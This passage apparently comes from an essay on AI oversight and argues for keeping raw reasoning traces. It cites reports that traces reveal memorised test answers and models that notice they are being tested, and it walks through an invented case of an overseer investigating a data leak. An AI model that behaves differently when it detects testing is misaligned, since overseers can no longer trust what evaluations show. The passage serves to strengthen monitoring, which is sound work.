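Open-ended reading can catch some of what these standards miss. Korbak and colleagues report that traces can reveal faults in the software around a model, memorised test answers and signs that a model has detected that it is being tested. Someone reading for another purpose can notice such things by accident, which is a reason to keep raw traces. If the overseer thinks to ask about customer data a month later, she can search the stored traces, whereas summaries written to check for tampering may have left out the relevant lines. In the invented example, the search would find nothing because the traces contain no information about the leak, and she would have to read the code.
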